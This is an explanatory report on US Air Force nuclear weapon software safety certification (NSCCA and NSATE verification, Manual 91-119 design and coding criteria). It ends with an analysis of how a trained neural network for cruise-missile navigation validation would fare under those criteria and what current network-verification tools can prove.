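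1. Certification plan: the software must send a Safing Command when the pilot withdraws consent.
2. Objective: withdrawing consent makes the bomb safe in every operating mode.
3. Requirement: the program sends the command within 100 milliseconds of the consent switch opening, even if the pilot is selecting another weapon at the time.
4. Procedure: open the switch at many different moments during weapon selection, record the messages to the bomb, and inspect every path in the code that could delay or lose the command.

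The verifiers trace these links forward from the plan to find any requirement that has no test, and backward from the tests to find objectives or requirements that have no basis in the plan, perhaps because someone misread it. Tracing the links does not reveal a hazard that the plan omitted.

The verifiers put the objectives, requirements, traces and summaries of their procedures into a Nuclear Safety Software Verification Plan, which the Safety Center must approve before they carry it out. They can submit parts of the plan as they finish them.

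The verifiers evaluate the software at the source-code level. They may use design documents and models, but not as the only basis for their conclusions, because a program does not always match its documentation. If a tool generated the code, a reviewer must still be able to understand it. The verifiers must also examine the version that the program office expects to certify, so a late change can invalidate some of their work.

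Reading the code is generally enough to check compliance with a rule, but the Department of the Air Force advises that running it is more likely to reveal anomalous behavior, especially in complex systems. The final tests for NSCCA and NSATE must use hardware equivalent to the production equipment or a demonstrably equivalent simulation. The department does not offer the simulation option for regression testing, which makes that rule stricter than the one for these two higher levels, though a developer is likely to have the real hardware anyway.

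If an update modifies software that needs NSCCA, the verifiers must analyze every component that interfaces with that software, not just the changed lines. A ten-line correction to the weapon control program could therefore require them to analyze the displays, the navigation software and the release equipment.

### Rebuilding the program

At the end of an NSCCA or NSATE, the verifiers should compile the source code they reviewed, using the same type and version of compiler as the developer, and compare the result bit by bit with the program the developer delivered. If necessary, they also convert the machine code back into readable instructions to examine any differences.

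Without this comparison, a careful review of the source code might reveal little about the program on the aircraft. The developer could have delivered an older version by mistake, or someone could have added instructions while building the program. Either would normally cause a mismatch. A match shows that the delivered program came from the reviewed source code, but not that the source code is correct.

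### Reporting a fault

The verifiers write a Discrepancy Report for each error they find in the design, code or documentation of a release candidate. The report should identify the nuclear safety requirement that the error violates. The Safety Center or its delegate decides whether the error affects safety, and the developer must correct or mitigate any error that does.

A Discrepancy Report should not reveal the procedure that found the error. For the fighter, the report could state that the aircraft loses the Safing Command if the pilot selects the new missile at the same moment, but it should not include the test script. The developer must then write its own test of the correction, and that test might not cover the same conditions.

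Reports normally go to the program office, but if an error looks like deliberate sabotage, the verifiers must report it directly to the Safety Center. This keeps the program office or the developer from delaying the report and makes it less likely that a saboteur in either organization would be warned.

### What NSCCA adds

Most testing checks whether a program does what it should. An NSCCA team must also show that the program performs its authorized functions "and nothing else". For example, a weapon control program that sends a prearm signal whenever the crew consents passes an ordinary test. If it also sends one on a certain date, only a search for unintended functions is likely to reveal the flaw.

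Testing alone can't prove that such a function is absent. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers as input has about 18 billion billion possible combinations, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take almost 600 years. An analyst can instead find every instruction that can generate the prearm signal and work backward to see what conditions lead to each one. This is feasible for a small program with clear connections but gets much harder as the program grows. Hecht and colleagues concluded that no practical set of methods covers every possible cause of a safety failure, and recommended keeping safety-critical software extremely simple and isolated.

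NSCCA also checks for deliberate faults. The verifiers must write their own requirements and procedures for finding sabotage before the program office shows them any written by the developer. Otherwise a dishonest developer could steer them toward harmless parts of the code. An NSATE team may instead use the developer's requirements and procedures from the start. This saves money but makes the team more likely to repeat the developer's oversights.

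The analysis itself could be a target, so the Department of the Air Force requires measures to protect it. The verifiers keep the source code, tools and procedures in a system that records each change so that whoever made it cannot later deny it. They also audit this system to confirm that they tested the right version with approved tools. NSATE requires only the industry's standard practices for security and version tracking.

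### Keeping the verifiers independent

NSCCA and NSATE teams must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. The Air Force standard *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF)* includes the same requirement in its definition of NSCCA. It lists NSCCA alongside ordinary independent verification as a way to evaluate nuclear critical software. Manual 91-119 contains the detailed rules.

The developer and the verifiers must not belong to the same company. If both are government teams, they may share a superior only at the level of a major command's commander or an agency's director. These rules protect the verifiers from a manager who is responsible for finishing the software and could cut their budget or ask them to overlook a fault.

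The program office chooses the verification organization, but the Safety Center must approve the choice. Program offices have schedules to meet, so the verifiers are not fully independent of those who want the software certified. As a partial safeguard, the verifiers send their final report directly to the Safety Center. The report must give the result of each procedure and name the person who carried it out.

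The verifiers may not share their methods, plans or other verification data with the developer, and each signs a nondisclosure agreement. A developer who knew the tests could adjust the software to pass them without fixing the underlying problem, and a saboteur could hide code where no test would find it. But secrecy also limits how closely verifiers can work with the developer. Hecht and colleagues described a Defense Department practice in which independent verifiers usually worked alongside the developer from the requirements phase, which gave early notice of problems. Verifiers who must conceal their methods can still report a problem early, but they can't give the developer much help in reproducing it.

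A developer also may not employ a former verifier on the program until three years after that person's last verification work, or until the length of the most recent release cycle has passed, if that is longer. If the last two operational releases were five years apart, the restriction lasts five years. The developer can still hire the person for a different program. By the time the restriction ends, the verifier's knowledge of the tests should be less useful. The restriction probably also discourages verifiers from being lenient with a company that might soon offer them a job.

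The bar does not apply in the other direction, so a programmer who left the developer to join the verifiers could end up reviewing their own code. The Safety Center would have to notice this when it considered whether the team was independent.

The verifiers must get their own copy of the development tools, from the original suppliers where possible. A saboteur could have altered the developer's compiler to insert hidden instructions into every program it builds. If the verifiers used that compiler, their copy of the program would contain the same hidden instructions as the delivered one, and the bit-for-bit comparison would show no difference.

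Buying a separate copy of the compiler doesn't protect against a fault that the supplier built into every copy. Hecht and colleagues advised verifiers to use different tools from the developer's for this sort of reason, but a different compiler would make an exact comparison impossible. The Department of the Air Force accepts a shared compiler but requires verifiers to develop or buy their analysis tools independently. This is a reasonable compromise, because a separate analysis tool can check the machine code for instructions that the compiler added.

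Some test laboratories are too expensive to duplicate, so the developer and the verifiers may share one, but not at the same time. For NSCCA, sharing also requires a justification and government-approved oversight. The program office should review the verifiers' activities with the Safety Center at least once a year.

### Origins in missile software

The early history of NSCCA is not well documented, but it is closely connected with intercontinental missiles. Before NSCCA became established, missile software developers did much of their own checking. In *Software Validation Study*, Brosius (1973) examined how his employer, Autonetics, had produced the onboard software for the Minuteman III between 1967 and 1972. He interviewed engineers, collected their files, and traced 13 software functions from requirement to delivered program. Some of his examples involved errors that verification had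 missed.

Brosius judged that the process had supported a highly successful weapon, but he called the program testing "relatively unstructured, undisciplined" and only marginally adequate for the needs of the time. Autonetics also built the guidance and control system, and its employees felt considerable pressure to keep the whole missile program on schedule. The software was hard to separate into parts because programmers wrote it in machine language for a computer with very little memory. Brosius wrote about quality and efficiency, not sabotage, so his study helps explain the need for independent testing but not the origin of NSCCA's security measures.

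NSCCA existed by the mid-1980s. According to a 1990s survey by NIST, the federal standards institute, NSCCA was created to comply with an Air Force regulation on nuclear systems. The survey cites a 1986 description of the method and an August 1987 regulation on certifying nuclear weapon software.

In the version NIST described, analysts divided a program into its lowest-level functions and dropped those that did not affect a nuclear critical event. They listed the rest in a table and rated each function's influence on each safety objective as high, medium or low. They used these ratings to choose evaluation techniques and decide where to focus their effort. In NIST's sample table, a function with high influence on two objectives received two kinds of evaluation, while the others received one. Separate security measures included background investigations, restricted test facilities and document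 controls.

NIST considered independence an advantage because it helped prevent "rubber-stamping", but noted that an NSCCA was only as effective as the analyses and tests its team chose. This is still true under the current rules, because the verifiers choose the procedures, subject to the Safety Center's approval of their plan.

A 1991 Department of Defense audit raised concerns about a potential conflict of interest in the Peacekeeper Rail Garrison, a program to put missiles on trains. A support contractor had prepared the work statements used to set staffing and work levels for the program's NSCCA, and had then carried out a nuclear safety review itself. The auditors found no biased judgment. However, a company that helps define the verification can affect how thorough it is, even if it had no part in writing the software.

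### What it costs and what it has found

The best public figures are for the Minuteman III. CBRNE Central published an award notice for a $99.12 million contract under which Northrop Grumman performed NSCCA and related independent testing until September 2020. The Department of War's *Contracts For Mar. 25, 2021* (2021) announced the next contract, which gave Peraton up to $360.42 million for NSCCA and NSATE through March 2039. The work sites for both contracts were Layton, Utah, and El Segundo, California.

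The ceiling works out to about $20 million a year, but actual spending has been lower. HigherGov's *FA820721D1001*, a compilation of federal award data, put the total at roughly $54 million to $56 million by June 2026, or a little over $10 million a year. HigherGov's *FA820721D1001-FA820726FB011* (2026) lists the current one-year order at $6.87 million, which pays for an estimated 36 full-time staff. These figures cover the verification contractor's work but exclude the developer's corrections and the Safety Center's own work.

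Peraton was the only bidder, and the government believed no other company could do the work. Peraton's experience is one likely reason. In WashingtonExec's *Peraton Inks $360M Air Force Contract for ICBM System* (2021), the company said it had supported the Minuteman III for more than 45 years. It had also developed simulators and emulators that let it test new software without disturbing the missiles on alert. A new competitor would have to build similar tools and be independent of the developer. But long experience with one system can lead a team to share the developer's assumptions. With a single supplier, the Air Force also has no easy way to get a second opinion.

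The results are much harder to judge than the cost. The contract records do not include the number or seriousness of the faults verifiers found, and there appears to be no detailed public account of any NSCCA's findings. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a list of past faults could help an attacker. Evidence from other fields doesn't help either. Hecht and colleagues looked for general data relating the method or cost of verification to the reliability of the finished software and found nothing useful.

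## The design and coding requirements

Most of the specific rules that verifiers check software against are in chapters 6 to 10 of Manual 91-119, which apply to any software that needs NSCCA or NSATE. The Department of the Air Force treats a failure to pass on a pilot's consent to prearm a bomb as a reliability problem, because the bomb is as safe as it was before, but it treats a failure to pass on the withdrawal of consent as a safety problem. The rules therefore tend to make it hard to ready a weapon and easy to make one safe.

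The department's assertion that none of its requirements will reduce a weapon system's reliability is too strong. Some require signals to a weapon to stop when the software detects a serious fault, so a false alarm could end a mission unnecessarily. Others, such as error correction in memory, make the system more reliable, and the overall effect may still be positive.

### Keeping people in control

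Software may send the final launch or release signal only after two distinct human actions, neither of which a person could perform by accident. The Department of the Air Force accepts either authorizing and prearming, or prearming and then commanding launch or release. After either pair, the software may send the final signal automatically. Unlocking a weapon before the nuclear mission starts doesn't count as one of the two actions. If ground staff unlocked a bomb before takeoff, for example, the crew would still have to prearm it and command its release.

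The hardware criteria limit this automation. Department of the Air Force Manual 91-118 requires the crew's consent to be present at the moment of release. If an aircraft can release several nuclear weapons, the crew must also show its intent separately for each target.

One pilot can perform both required actions. Other rules create the need for a second person. Manual 91-118, for example, requires that no single operator of a ground-launched missile system be able to send the authorization "or" launch command. In September 2023 a guidance memorandum changed "or" to "and". The new wording could mean only that one operator must not be able to send both commands, which would be a weaker protection. The memorandum was to expire after a year unless the department incorporated it into the manual first.

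A single action must be enough to withdraw consent. The software must then cancel its earlier signals and return to its previous state, and it must be able to do this at any time until launch or release. It must finish within the time that operations normally allow or the time left before something irreversible happens, whichever is shorter. For example, if operations normally allow two seconds but the bomb will leave the aircraft in half a second, the software must finish within half a second.

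Designers should also avoid systems in which a person must act to stop a signal. The Department of the Air Force gives the example of a system that prearms a weapon automatically unless the operator activates a switch. A distracted or injured operator would then appear to consent.

Several rules address mistakes at the controls. On an aircraft's multifunction display, pressing the same button twice must not turn "lock" into "unlock". Only one crew member at a time may control the weapon system or enter target data. Weapon status must appear on its own display or in a fixed area of a larger one. A warning about an abnormal condition must remain until someone acknowledges it.

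The rule against storing the prearm pattern in a usable form also covers source code and configuration files. The software can assemble the pattern only after an operator acts, and it must overwrite the pattern in memory after sending it. At any other time, the software would hold no complete pattern that a fault could cause it to send.

### Responding to faults

Under Manual 91-119, the software must detect faults that could affect a Critical Signal, whether they come from broken hardware, a programming error or an attack. If it cannot recover from a fault, it must return to a known safe state and "stop all Critical Signal propagation". The Safing Command is itself a Critical Signal, but the Department of the Air Force clearly does not intend this rule to block it, because it also requires the software to attempt to send a Safing Command after a failure, even if the weapon is about to lose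 power.

The Safing Command takes priority over every other message. If 40 display updates are waiting when a pilot withdraws consent, the Safing Command must go ahead of them. The task that sends it needs a similar priority on the processor, because the command cannot enter the queue until that task has created it.

Each nuclear critical processor needs a hardware watchdog timer, because a frozen program cannot report its own failure. The timer is a separate circuit that counts down while the processor runs. Working software resets the count at regular intervals. If the resets stop, the timer reaches zero and sends a warning, and the software must then shut down in a controlled way and return to a safe state.

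A badly frozen program might not respond to the warning. The department suggests putting a small, separate device between the main processor and the critical function. The processor sends the device a "keep alive" message at intervals, and if the messages stop, the device turns off all the critical functions. Because the device has only one job, it is much easier to verify than a large program and its operating system. The designers can rely on it to make the weapon safe, so they have less to prove about the main software's reliability.

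Other requirements cover starting up and shutting down. The system must treat a program load as failed until the load is confirmed. The software must test its memory before using it, clear any old contents, and start in a safe state. It must fill unused permanent memory with a pattern that produces a known, safe response if the processor runs it. After an unexpected power loss, the system must make a controlled transition to a safe state.

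### Protecting data from corruption

Computers store commands and weapon states as bits, and electrical noise or radiation can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. The Department of the Air Force requires that the codes for Critical Signals, commands and states differ enough that flipping any two bits cannot turn one valid code into another of the same type.

Suppose a program uses the six bits 010110 for "safe" and 011010 for "prearmed". The codes differ only in the third and fourth bits, so if noise flips both, "safe" becomes "prearmed" and the software cannot detect the error. If the "prearmed" code were 100010 instead, it would differ from "safe" in three bits, the first, second and fourth. There are 6 ways to flip one bit of the "safe" code and 15 ways to flip two, and none of the 21 results is 100010. The software can therefore detect any of these errors and treat it as a fault.

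The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions in which they differ. Every pair of valid codes must have a distance of at least three, so that no two bit flips can turn one valid code into another.

A distance of three bits between the codes is not enough if the software also repairs errors. If noise flips the first two bits of "safe" (010110), the result is 100110, which is two bits from "safe" but only one from "prearmed". A program that replaced it with the nearest valid code would change a safe state into a prearmed one. If "prearmed" is 101010 instead, the two codes differ by four bits, and the program can correct any single flip and reject any double flip without confusing the two states. The department requires this level of error handling in all volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. The software may try to repair a prearm pattern or an authorization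 code only with a mathematically deterministic correction method.

Real codes are usually longer, and designers must make the distances between them as large as possible. One code must not be the inverse of another, since a fault that inverted every bit would turn one into the other. The department also forbids codes of all zeros or all ones, probably because broken memory and disconnected wires often produce them. Within the software, a code that represents a state must not also be a valid command.

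Large Hamming distances protect against accidental changes but not against an attacker who can choose which bits to change. Messages that carry Critical Signals therefore need protection against deliberate alteration and forgery, and the receiver must authenticate the sender if the message travels by radio or outside the weapon system's immediate control. The software must validate Critical Signals bit by bit wherever they come from. It must do the same for other data from equipment the Air Force has not certified, including equipment from the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy.

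Corruption can also occur before the software reaches the weapon system. If developers transmit critical software by radio or over an outside link, they must protect it with encryption, digital signatures or a similar method. This requirement does not apply if the weapon system stores the software in a form that cannot be corrupted and checks it at every restart. If a program office does not properly meet the requirement, any system that could modify the software may need NSCCA. For write-once discs, developers must record everything in one session and close the disc to further changes. They then compare every bit with the original, using a different program from the one that wrote the disc.

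### Making the software predictable

Verification is most useful if the software behaves during a mission as it did when the verifiers examined it. The Department of the Air Force therefore bans several common programming techniques. It doesn't give a reason for every ban, but most are familiar from other safety-critical work:

| Requirement | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|
| Ada, C or C++ for new programs | An immature language may behave in ways the verifiers do not expect |
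| No self-modifying code | The program in use could differ from the one the verifiers checked |
| No just-in-time compilation | The computer could produce different machine instructions each time the program ran |
| No memory allocation after start-up | The program could run out of memory during a mission |
| No unused code | A fault or an attacker could trigger instructions that nobody tested |
| No global variables | One part of the program could change a value that another part relies on |
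| No uninitialized variables | The program could act on whatever data an earlier task left in memory |
| No unlimited recursion | A function that keeps calling itself could exhaust the memory |

C and C++ allow most of the constructs in this table, so the choice of language alone provides little protection. Developers must also follow recognized coding guidelines, such as those of the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, and should use automated tools to check that they have. To find unused code, the department prefers that testers record which statements run during the tests. Any that never run are either unused or untested. Developers may keep error-handling code that is almost impossible to trigger in a test if they document it in the Nuclear Surety Evaluation.

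The rules are stricter for software that cancels Critical Signals or issues Safing Commands, because a delay in either could leave a weapon prearmed. This software may not use any technique that makes the order of execution unpredictable, such as random algorithms or assigning tasks to processor cores while the program runs. It must also meet its deadlines under the heaviest possible processor load. The department does not consider the speed of other Critical Signals a safety concern.

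The ban on non-deterministic execution therefore does not apply to a program that helps generate a prearm signal but has no role in canceling it. That program must still behave predictably. Under a general requirement, the developer's coding standards must mandate deterministic execution, and application software must use the same memory layout every time it runs. The manual does not explain how this requirement differs in practice from the specific ban. A program office unsure how the two apply to its software would need the Safety Center to decide.

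Unpredictable behavior can also come from other people's code and tools. Developers may use open-source or commercial software only if they can obtain the source code and review it as thoroughly as certification requires. They must buy compilers without revealing the compilers' purpose, for instance through a "blind" purchase. A supplier has less opportunity to tamper with a customer's copy if it doesn't know who the customer is.

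If the current development standards aren't feasible, developers can modify certified software under its original standard, which may date from 1988. They must keep the original programming language unless the Safety Center approves a change. This avoids the risk of rewriting a program that works, but some nuclear software may therefore remain in languages the department would not recommend today.

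### Separating critical code from everything else

The operating system can give each program its own region of memory, called a partition, to keep a program such as a maintenance log from overwriting the weapon control program's data. A circuit called a memory management unit checks every attempt to read or write memory and blocks any that falls outside the program's partition.

If the software runs on a real-time operating system, which is built to respond within strict time limits, the Department of the Air Force requires partitioning that meets the aviation standard ARINC 653 or an equivalent. The standard also divides up processor time so that a runaway program can't keep the others from running. Within each program, the instructions must be readable but not writable, and the data must not be executable. This prevents errors from overwriting the instructions and attackers from running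 instructions they have inserted as data.

These protections depend heavily on the operating system, but the developer does not have to review its source code if it meets the department's other criteria. The product must have been on the market for at least five years, with fewer than two changes a year on average to the core of its scheduler. Its maker must also add features and fix defects at least once a year, which shows that the product is still supported. The exemption is practical because few program offices could review a commercial operating system line by line, but it means that confidence in the partitions depends partly on the product's track record.

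General-purpose computers, such as ordinary workstations, may not be part of any component that can affect a Critical Signal. They are complex, and their operating systems usually cannot guarantee a response by a strict deadline. The department recommends them only for limited jobs such as running test equipment or checking security credentials. If Critical Signal data must pass through one, a second general-purpose computer with a separate configuration can validate it.

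A designer can instead build a critical function into the circuits of a logic chip, so that it doesn't need a program. The department prefers chips that can be configured only once. The weapon system must check a reprogrammable chip's configuration each time it loads. For a custom chip, the verifiers must show that the finished chip is logically equivalent to the design, in case someone added circuits during manufacturing.

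Attachment 2, which the department added in August 2022, bans continuous delivery of nuclear critical software and sets conditions for using it elsewhere. Continuous delivery relies on the developer's own testing, which the department considers insufficient for nuclear weapons. The department points out that civil aviation and nuclear power regulators also require independent verification.

Because data may flow only outward from the critical software, other software may not even request a status report, since the request would be an input. A data bus with a controller that manages traffic in both directions does not qualify as one-way. If the regression tests take too long for the release schedule, the program office should add test resources instead of cutting tests. Once enough changes accumulate in the surrounding software, the Safety Center can require another NSCCA of the critical software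 even if it hasn't changed.

### Criteria for the whole weapon system

Switches, wires and mechanical locks also control a weapon, and Manual 91-118 sets the criteria for them. The Department of the Air Force requires designs in which the failure of one component cannot authorize, prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon. The designs must also prevent two independent human errors or unauthorized acts from doing so before authorized nuclear actions begin.

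The manual describes two ways to control a critical function. Under the Energy Control Concept, a device works whenever it receives enough energy, so designers must keep energy away from it. Under the Information Control Concept, the device also needs a particular pattern of signals, which a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. Many current systems use the second concept or a combination of the two. Because a computer can produce such a pattern, its software becomes more important to safety.

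Other criteria require the hardware to fail safely. In a ground-launched missile system, the absence of an "arm" signal must not count as a "safe" signal, or a broken wire could be mistaken for a command. If an aircraft's main power fails, a backup must automatically provide a way to make the weapon safe and lock the release system. Before jettisoning a nuclear weapon, an aircraft must try to make it safe.

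The department also sets numerical limits on accidents caused by faults and failures in the weapon system:

| Event | Probability must be below | Counted for each |
|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent prearm signal | 1 in 1 million | Delivery vehicle, over the system's lifetime |
| Failure of the arming and fuzing system after prearming but before launch or release | 1 in 10,000 | Prearmed weapon |
| Accidental ignition of a missile's propulsion system | 1 in 10 million | Missile, over the system's lifetime |
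| Inadvertent programmed launch of a ground-launched missile | 1 in 1 trillion | Missile, over the system's lifetime |
| Inadvertent release while the lock is closed | 1 in 1 million | Weapon station, over the system's lifetime |
| Inadvertent release while the lock is open | 1 in 1,000 | Unlocking |
| False navigation validation signal | 1 in 1,000 | Missile |
| Stray power or messages at the weapon's connector, other than the prearm signal | 1 in 10,000 | Delivery vehicle, over the system's lifetime |

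Most of these limits apply in normal environments. For intercontinental missiles, the arming limit applies after launch but before the missile releases its warheads. Each limit covers a single vehicle or weapon, so the risk across a fleet is higher. If each of 100 bombers only just met the limit on prearming, the chance that at least one of them would ever send an inadvertent prearm signal would be about 1 in 10,000.

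Separate limits apply to the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT. In addition to the limits of one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime and one in a million in an accident, the department requires the chance to be less than 1 in 10,000 for a weapon that a crew has prearmed and deliberately launched or released, but that has not received its arming signal. The Department of Energy also requires "one-point safety", which means that if a warhead's high explosive begins to detonate at a single point, perhaps because a bullet hit it, the chance of such a yield must not exceed one in a million. The warhead must meet this limit without relying on a safing device.

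The one-in-a-billion limit assumes that the warhead receives no enabling signals. Software that sent a prearm signal by mistake would supply one of them, so the warhead's safety depends partly on the software around it.

### Why the software has no failure limit

Manual 91-119 sets no comparable failure probability for software. The Department of the Air Force tells developers to identify the faults that could affect Critical Signals and to set maximum acceptable rates for temporary and recoverable faults, but the manual does not specify how low those rates must be. Verifiers check that the list of faults is complete.

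The system's numerical limits also apply to software. Under Manual 91-118, the Department of the Air Force requires proof that all certified equipment that interfaces with a critical function meets the limits in the table. This equipment includes an aircraft's weapon computer and its software. Neither manual explains how to calculate the software's share of the risk.

Testing alone cannot establish the probability of an inadvertent prearm signal. To show with 95 percent confidence that it is below one in a million per lifetime, testers would need to simulate about three million lifetimes without a failure. For a limit of one in a trillion, they would need to simulate about three trillion. The simulations would also have to represent real service accurately.

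Software also fails differently from hardware. A switch may wear out at a fairly predictable rate, but a programming error is present in every copy from the beginning and causes a failure whenever certain conditions occur. The probability of failure depends on how often they occur, which the developer may not know. Detailed design and coding rules are a reasonable response to this difficulty, but complying with them does not produce a failure rate. An analyst who needs one for the system's risk assessment must therefore rely partly on judgment.

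Launch and authorization codes sent between a launch center and its missiles must meet numerical standards for deliberate unauthorized launch. These standards are also absent from the public record, and designers have to ask the Safety Center for them.

### The rewrite that began in 2025

In June 2025, the Safety Center held its conference at Kirtland Air Force Base, New Mexico, to rewrite Manual 91-119. A photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) names Loren Teigland, a software surety engineer at the center, as the conference's leader. By July 2026 the new edition was more than six months overdue, and it does not appear to have been published since.

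Little is known about the new text. According to the caption, Teigland presented changes to section 4.3.1.2. The 2022 edition has no paragraph with that number, so the draft probably reorganizes or expands the chapter on verification. Segura reported that the rewrite was also meant to give acquisition programs more flexibility in development. Colonel Andrew Lazar, the chief of the Weapons Safety Division, said his team was there to help systems reach their users "without slowing you down". These statements could mean looser rules on development methods or only clearer wording of the current ones.

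## Putting a learned component through the criteria

The 2022 edition of Department of the Air Force Manual 91-119 does not mention machine learning. The results below are therefore an analysis of how its text would apply to a neural network, not rulings by the Safety Center. The rewrite of the manual that began in 2025 could change these results.

Suppose a developer wants to put a network in an air-launched nuclear cruise missile. The network compares a radar image of the ground with a stored map and scores how well they match. If the score is high enough, the missile treats its position as confirmed and sends the navigation validation signal, which the warhead's fuze needs in order to work. The image and the map each have 64 by 64 points, so the network takes in 8,192 brightness values. It passes them through two layers of 120 units. Each unit multiplies every value it receives by a weight,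 adds up the results, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. A last step combines the 120 remaining values into one score. The network has about one million weights, which fill a 4-megabyte file. Training is finished, so the weights no longer change.

The weights count as software because the manual's definition includes external parameters and data files. That clause applies however the developer produced the files, so it covers weights trained from examples, even though the manual describes its subject as products of "automatic translation from a design language". Because the network determines whether a Critical Signal goes out, it is nuclear critical software and needs NSCCA.

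### Results by clause

| Paragraph | Requirement | Result for the network |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2.2 | Ada, C or C++ | Meets it: the program that does the multiplication can be in C |
| 9.2.5 | Same memory layout in every run | Meets it: every list of numbers has a fixed length |
| 8.15.4, 8.15.5 | No unlimited recursion, no memory allocation after start-up | Meets it: the program needs neither |
| 8.3.3 | Fielded version identical to the certified one | Meets it: a bit-for-bit comparison covers the weights too |
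| 8.15.1 | No unused code | Meets it in form: one image runs nearly every line |
| 8.13.5 | Check sensor data for valid values | Meets it in form: valid values can make up a misleading image |
| 8.10.5 | Detect faults that affect Critical Signals | Meets it in form: a wrong match triggers no fault |
| 8.12.2 | Error-resistant codes for states | Meets it in form: the final "yes" or "no" can use such a code, but the score behind it cannot |
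| 8.2.1.1 | Trace requirements to the lowest unit of software | Cannot now meet it |
| 8.2.7 | Break the software down by function | Cannot now meet it |
| 4.4.3.1 | Intelligible, easily audited source code | Cannot now meet it for the weights |
| 4.6.4 | Perform only authorized functions | Cannot now meet it |

In some ways a frozen network is easier to check than ordinary software. The program around the weights might be 50 lines of C. It does the same number of multiplications for every image, so engineers can easily measure its running time. If the network also issued Safing Commands, it would have to meet strict deadlines and avoid non-deterministic execution, and it could probably do both on a single processor core.

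Developers often run networks on graphics processors, which may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next and so round them differently. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same input could produce different outputs on different hardware, and that the difference sometimes decided whether a network had violated the property under test. The rule that final tests use production-equivalent hardware is therefore useful for networks.

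Memory errors can also corrupt a model's weights. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping one bit can change a weight from 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The error correction that the manual already requires would repair a single flipped bit.

It is less clear how the verifiers would rebuild the software. They can recompile the C program and compare it with the developer's version, but the weights have no source code in the usual sense. If the verifiers treat the weight file as source code, they only have to confirm that the missile contains the same file they examined. If they treat it as the output of a tool run on training data, they have to repeat the training and get the same million numbers, which would take the same data in the same order, the same random starting values and the same arithmetic. The manual does not settle which reading is right. The first is much easier to satisfy, but it leaves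 the training unchecked.

### Requirements that a network meets only in form

Recording which statements run during testing helps find unused code in ordinary programs, because different situations usually run different lines. The network runs the same lines for every image, but different images change which units output zero. A coverage tool would therefore show full coverage after the first image, even though 240 units could have as many as 2^240 combinations of zero and nonzero outputs, a 73-digit number.

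The Department of the Air Force also recommends fuzzing, in which testers feed a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs. Fuzzing might expose a crash in the C program, but it would reveal little about how accurate the network would be in flight, because random brightness values look like static rather than the fields and towns the missile will fly over.

The rule on sensor data has a similar weakness. The software can confirm that all the brightness values from the radar are within the permitted range even if the image shows smoke or a jammer's pattern. Fault detection doesn't help either, because a network that matches the wrong valley to the map with high confidence is still running as built and doesn't trigger the watchdog timer.

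### Requirements that a network cannot now meet

The manual calls the function or procedure the typical lowest unit of software, so a developer could write that "do not confirm a false position" traces to the function that scores images. But every other requirement for the network would trace to the same function, so the trace would not help a verifier find the part that carries out a given one. The department also expects developers to divide software by what each part does and to limit how the parts interact. Nobody assigned tasks to the network's 240 units, and each unit in the first layer affects every unit in the second. The Safety Center would have good reason to reject such a trace.

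The weights do not easily satisfy the rule on intelligible source code. A reviewer who spent one second on each would need about 280 hours to read the file. If weight number 417,203 is −0.0318, the reviewer has no practical way to tell what it is for, or whether −0.0418 would be more dangerous.

The NSCCA requirement to show that software does nothing unauthorized is the hardest to meet. Analysts check ordinary programs by working backward from the instruction that sends a signal. Here, that leads to a comparison between the score and a threshold, and the score depends on all one million weights.

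### What verification tools can prove

Some programs can prove some properties of a trained network. The user specifies a set of inputs and a property, for example that the network answers "no match" for every image within a small distance of a given one. The program proves the property, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

Most of the leading tools calculate ranges. If *a* and *b* are each between 0 and 1, then 2*a* − *b* is between −1 and 2. The tool repeats this calculation through every layer until it has a range for the final score. If the whole range is below the threshold, the property holds for every input in the set, including untested ones. But the ranges are often too wide. If two units both output the brightness of the same point, their difference is always zero, yet simple range arithmetic puts it between −1 and 1. The tool then splits the problem into smaller cases,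 such as one where a unit outputs zero and one where it does not, and calculates each separately, but every further split can double the work.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, their report on an annual competition that shows the state of the art. The competition included fully connected networks with 1.1 million parameters and an image classifier with 138 million, so size alone does not rule out verifying the missile's network. The difficulty is that each proof covers very little. In one set of problems, the task is to determine whether a robot's vision system still recognizes an object when its camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimeter, while a cruise missile's position is uncertain by meters at least.

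Even proofs about small changes often fail. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained specifically to make such proofs possible. Given 1,000 seconds per task, the leading tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks. One network classified 83.5 percent of test images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 66.0 percent that the answer would stay correct if brightness changed by up to 2 steps on a 255-step scale. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design, trained for the larger changes, classified 57.2 percent correctly and the tool could prove 35.5 percent, so a weapon component with that result would have no guarantee for most images.

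Much smaller networks do better. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark in which the tools must prove a safety property over the whole range of states a control system can be in. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. A developer who needs a proof would be wise to give the network a few physical measurements, such as speed and altitude, instead of an image.

The tools can also be wrong. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that three of the seven tools gave answers that were incorrect or lacked the required counterexample. One of the three does not claim to give rigorous proofs, but another gave five such answers and still came second overall. An NSCCA team should therefore confirm an important proof with a second, independent tool.

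Even with faster and more reliable tools, verifiers would still need to know what to prove. To show that the missile never confirms a false position, they would need a definition, in terms of brightness values, of which radar images come from the wrong place. If a programmer could write that definition, the missile would not need the network. Verifiers can show that the network's outputs are stable near chosen images, but they have no complete description of its authorized function to check the rest of its behavior against.

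### How much testing would take the place of proof

Testers can instead try the network on many examples and put a statistical upper limit on its failure rate. If it fails each trial with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent confidence limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three thousand trials without a failure support a limit of 1 in 1,000, and a limit of 1 in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

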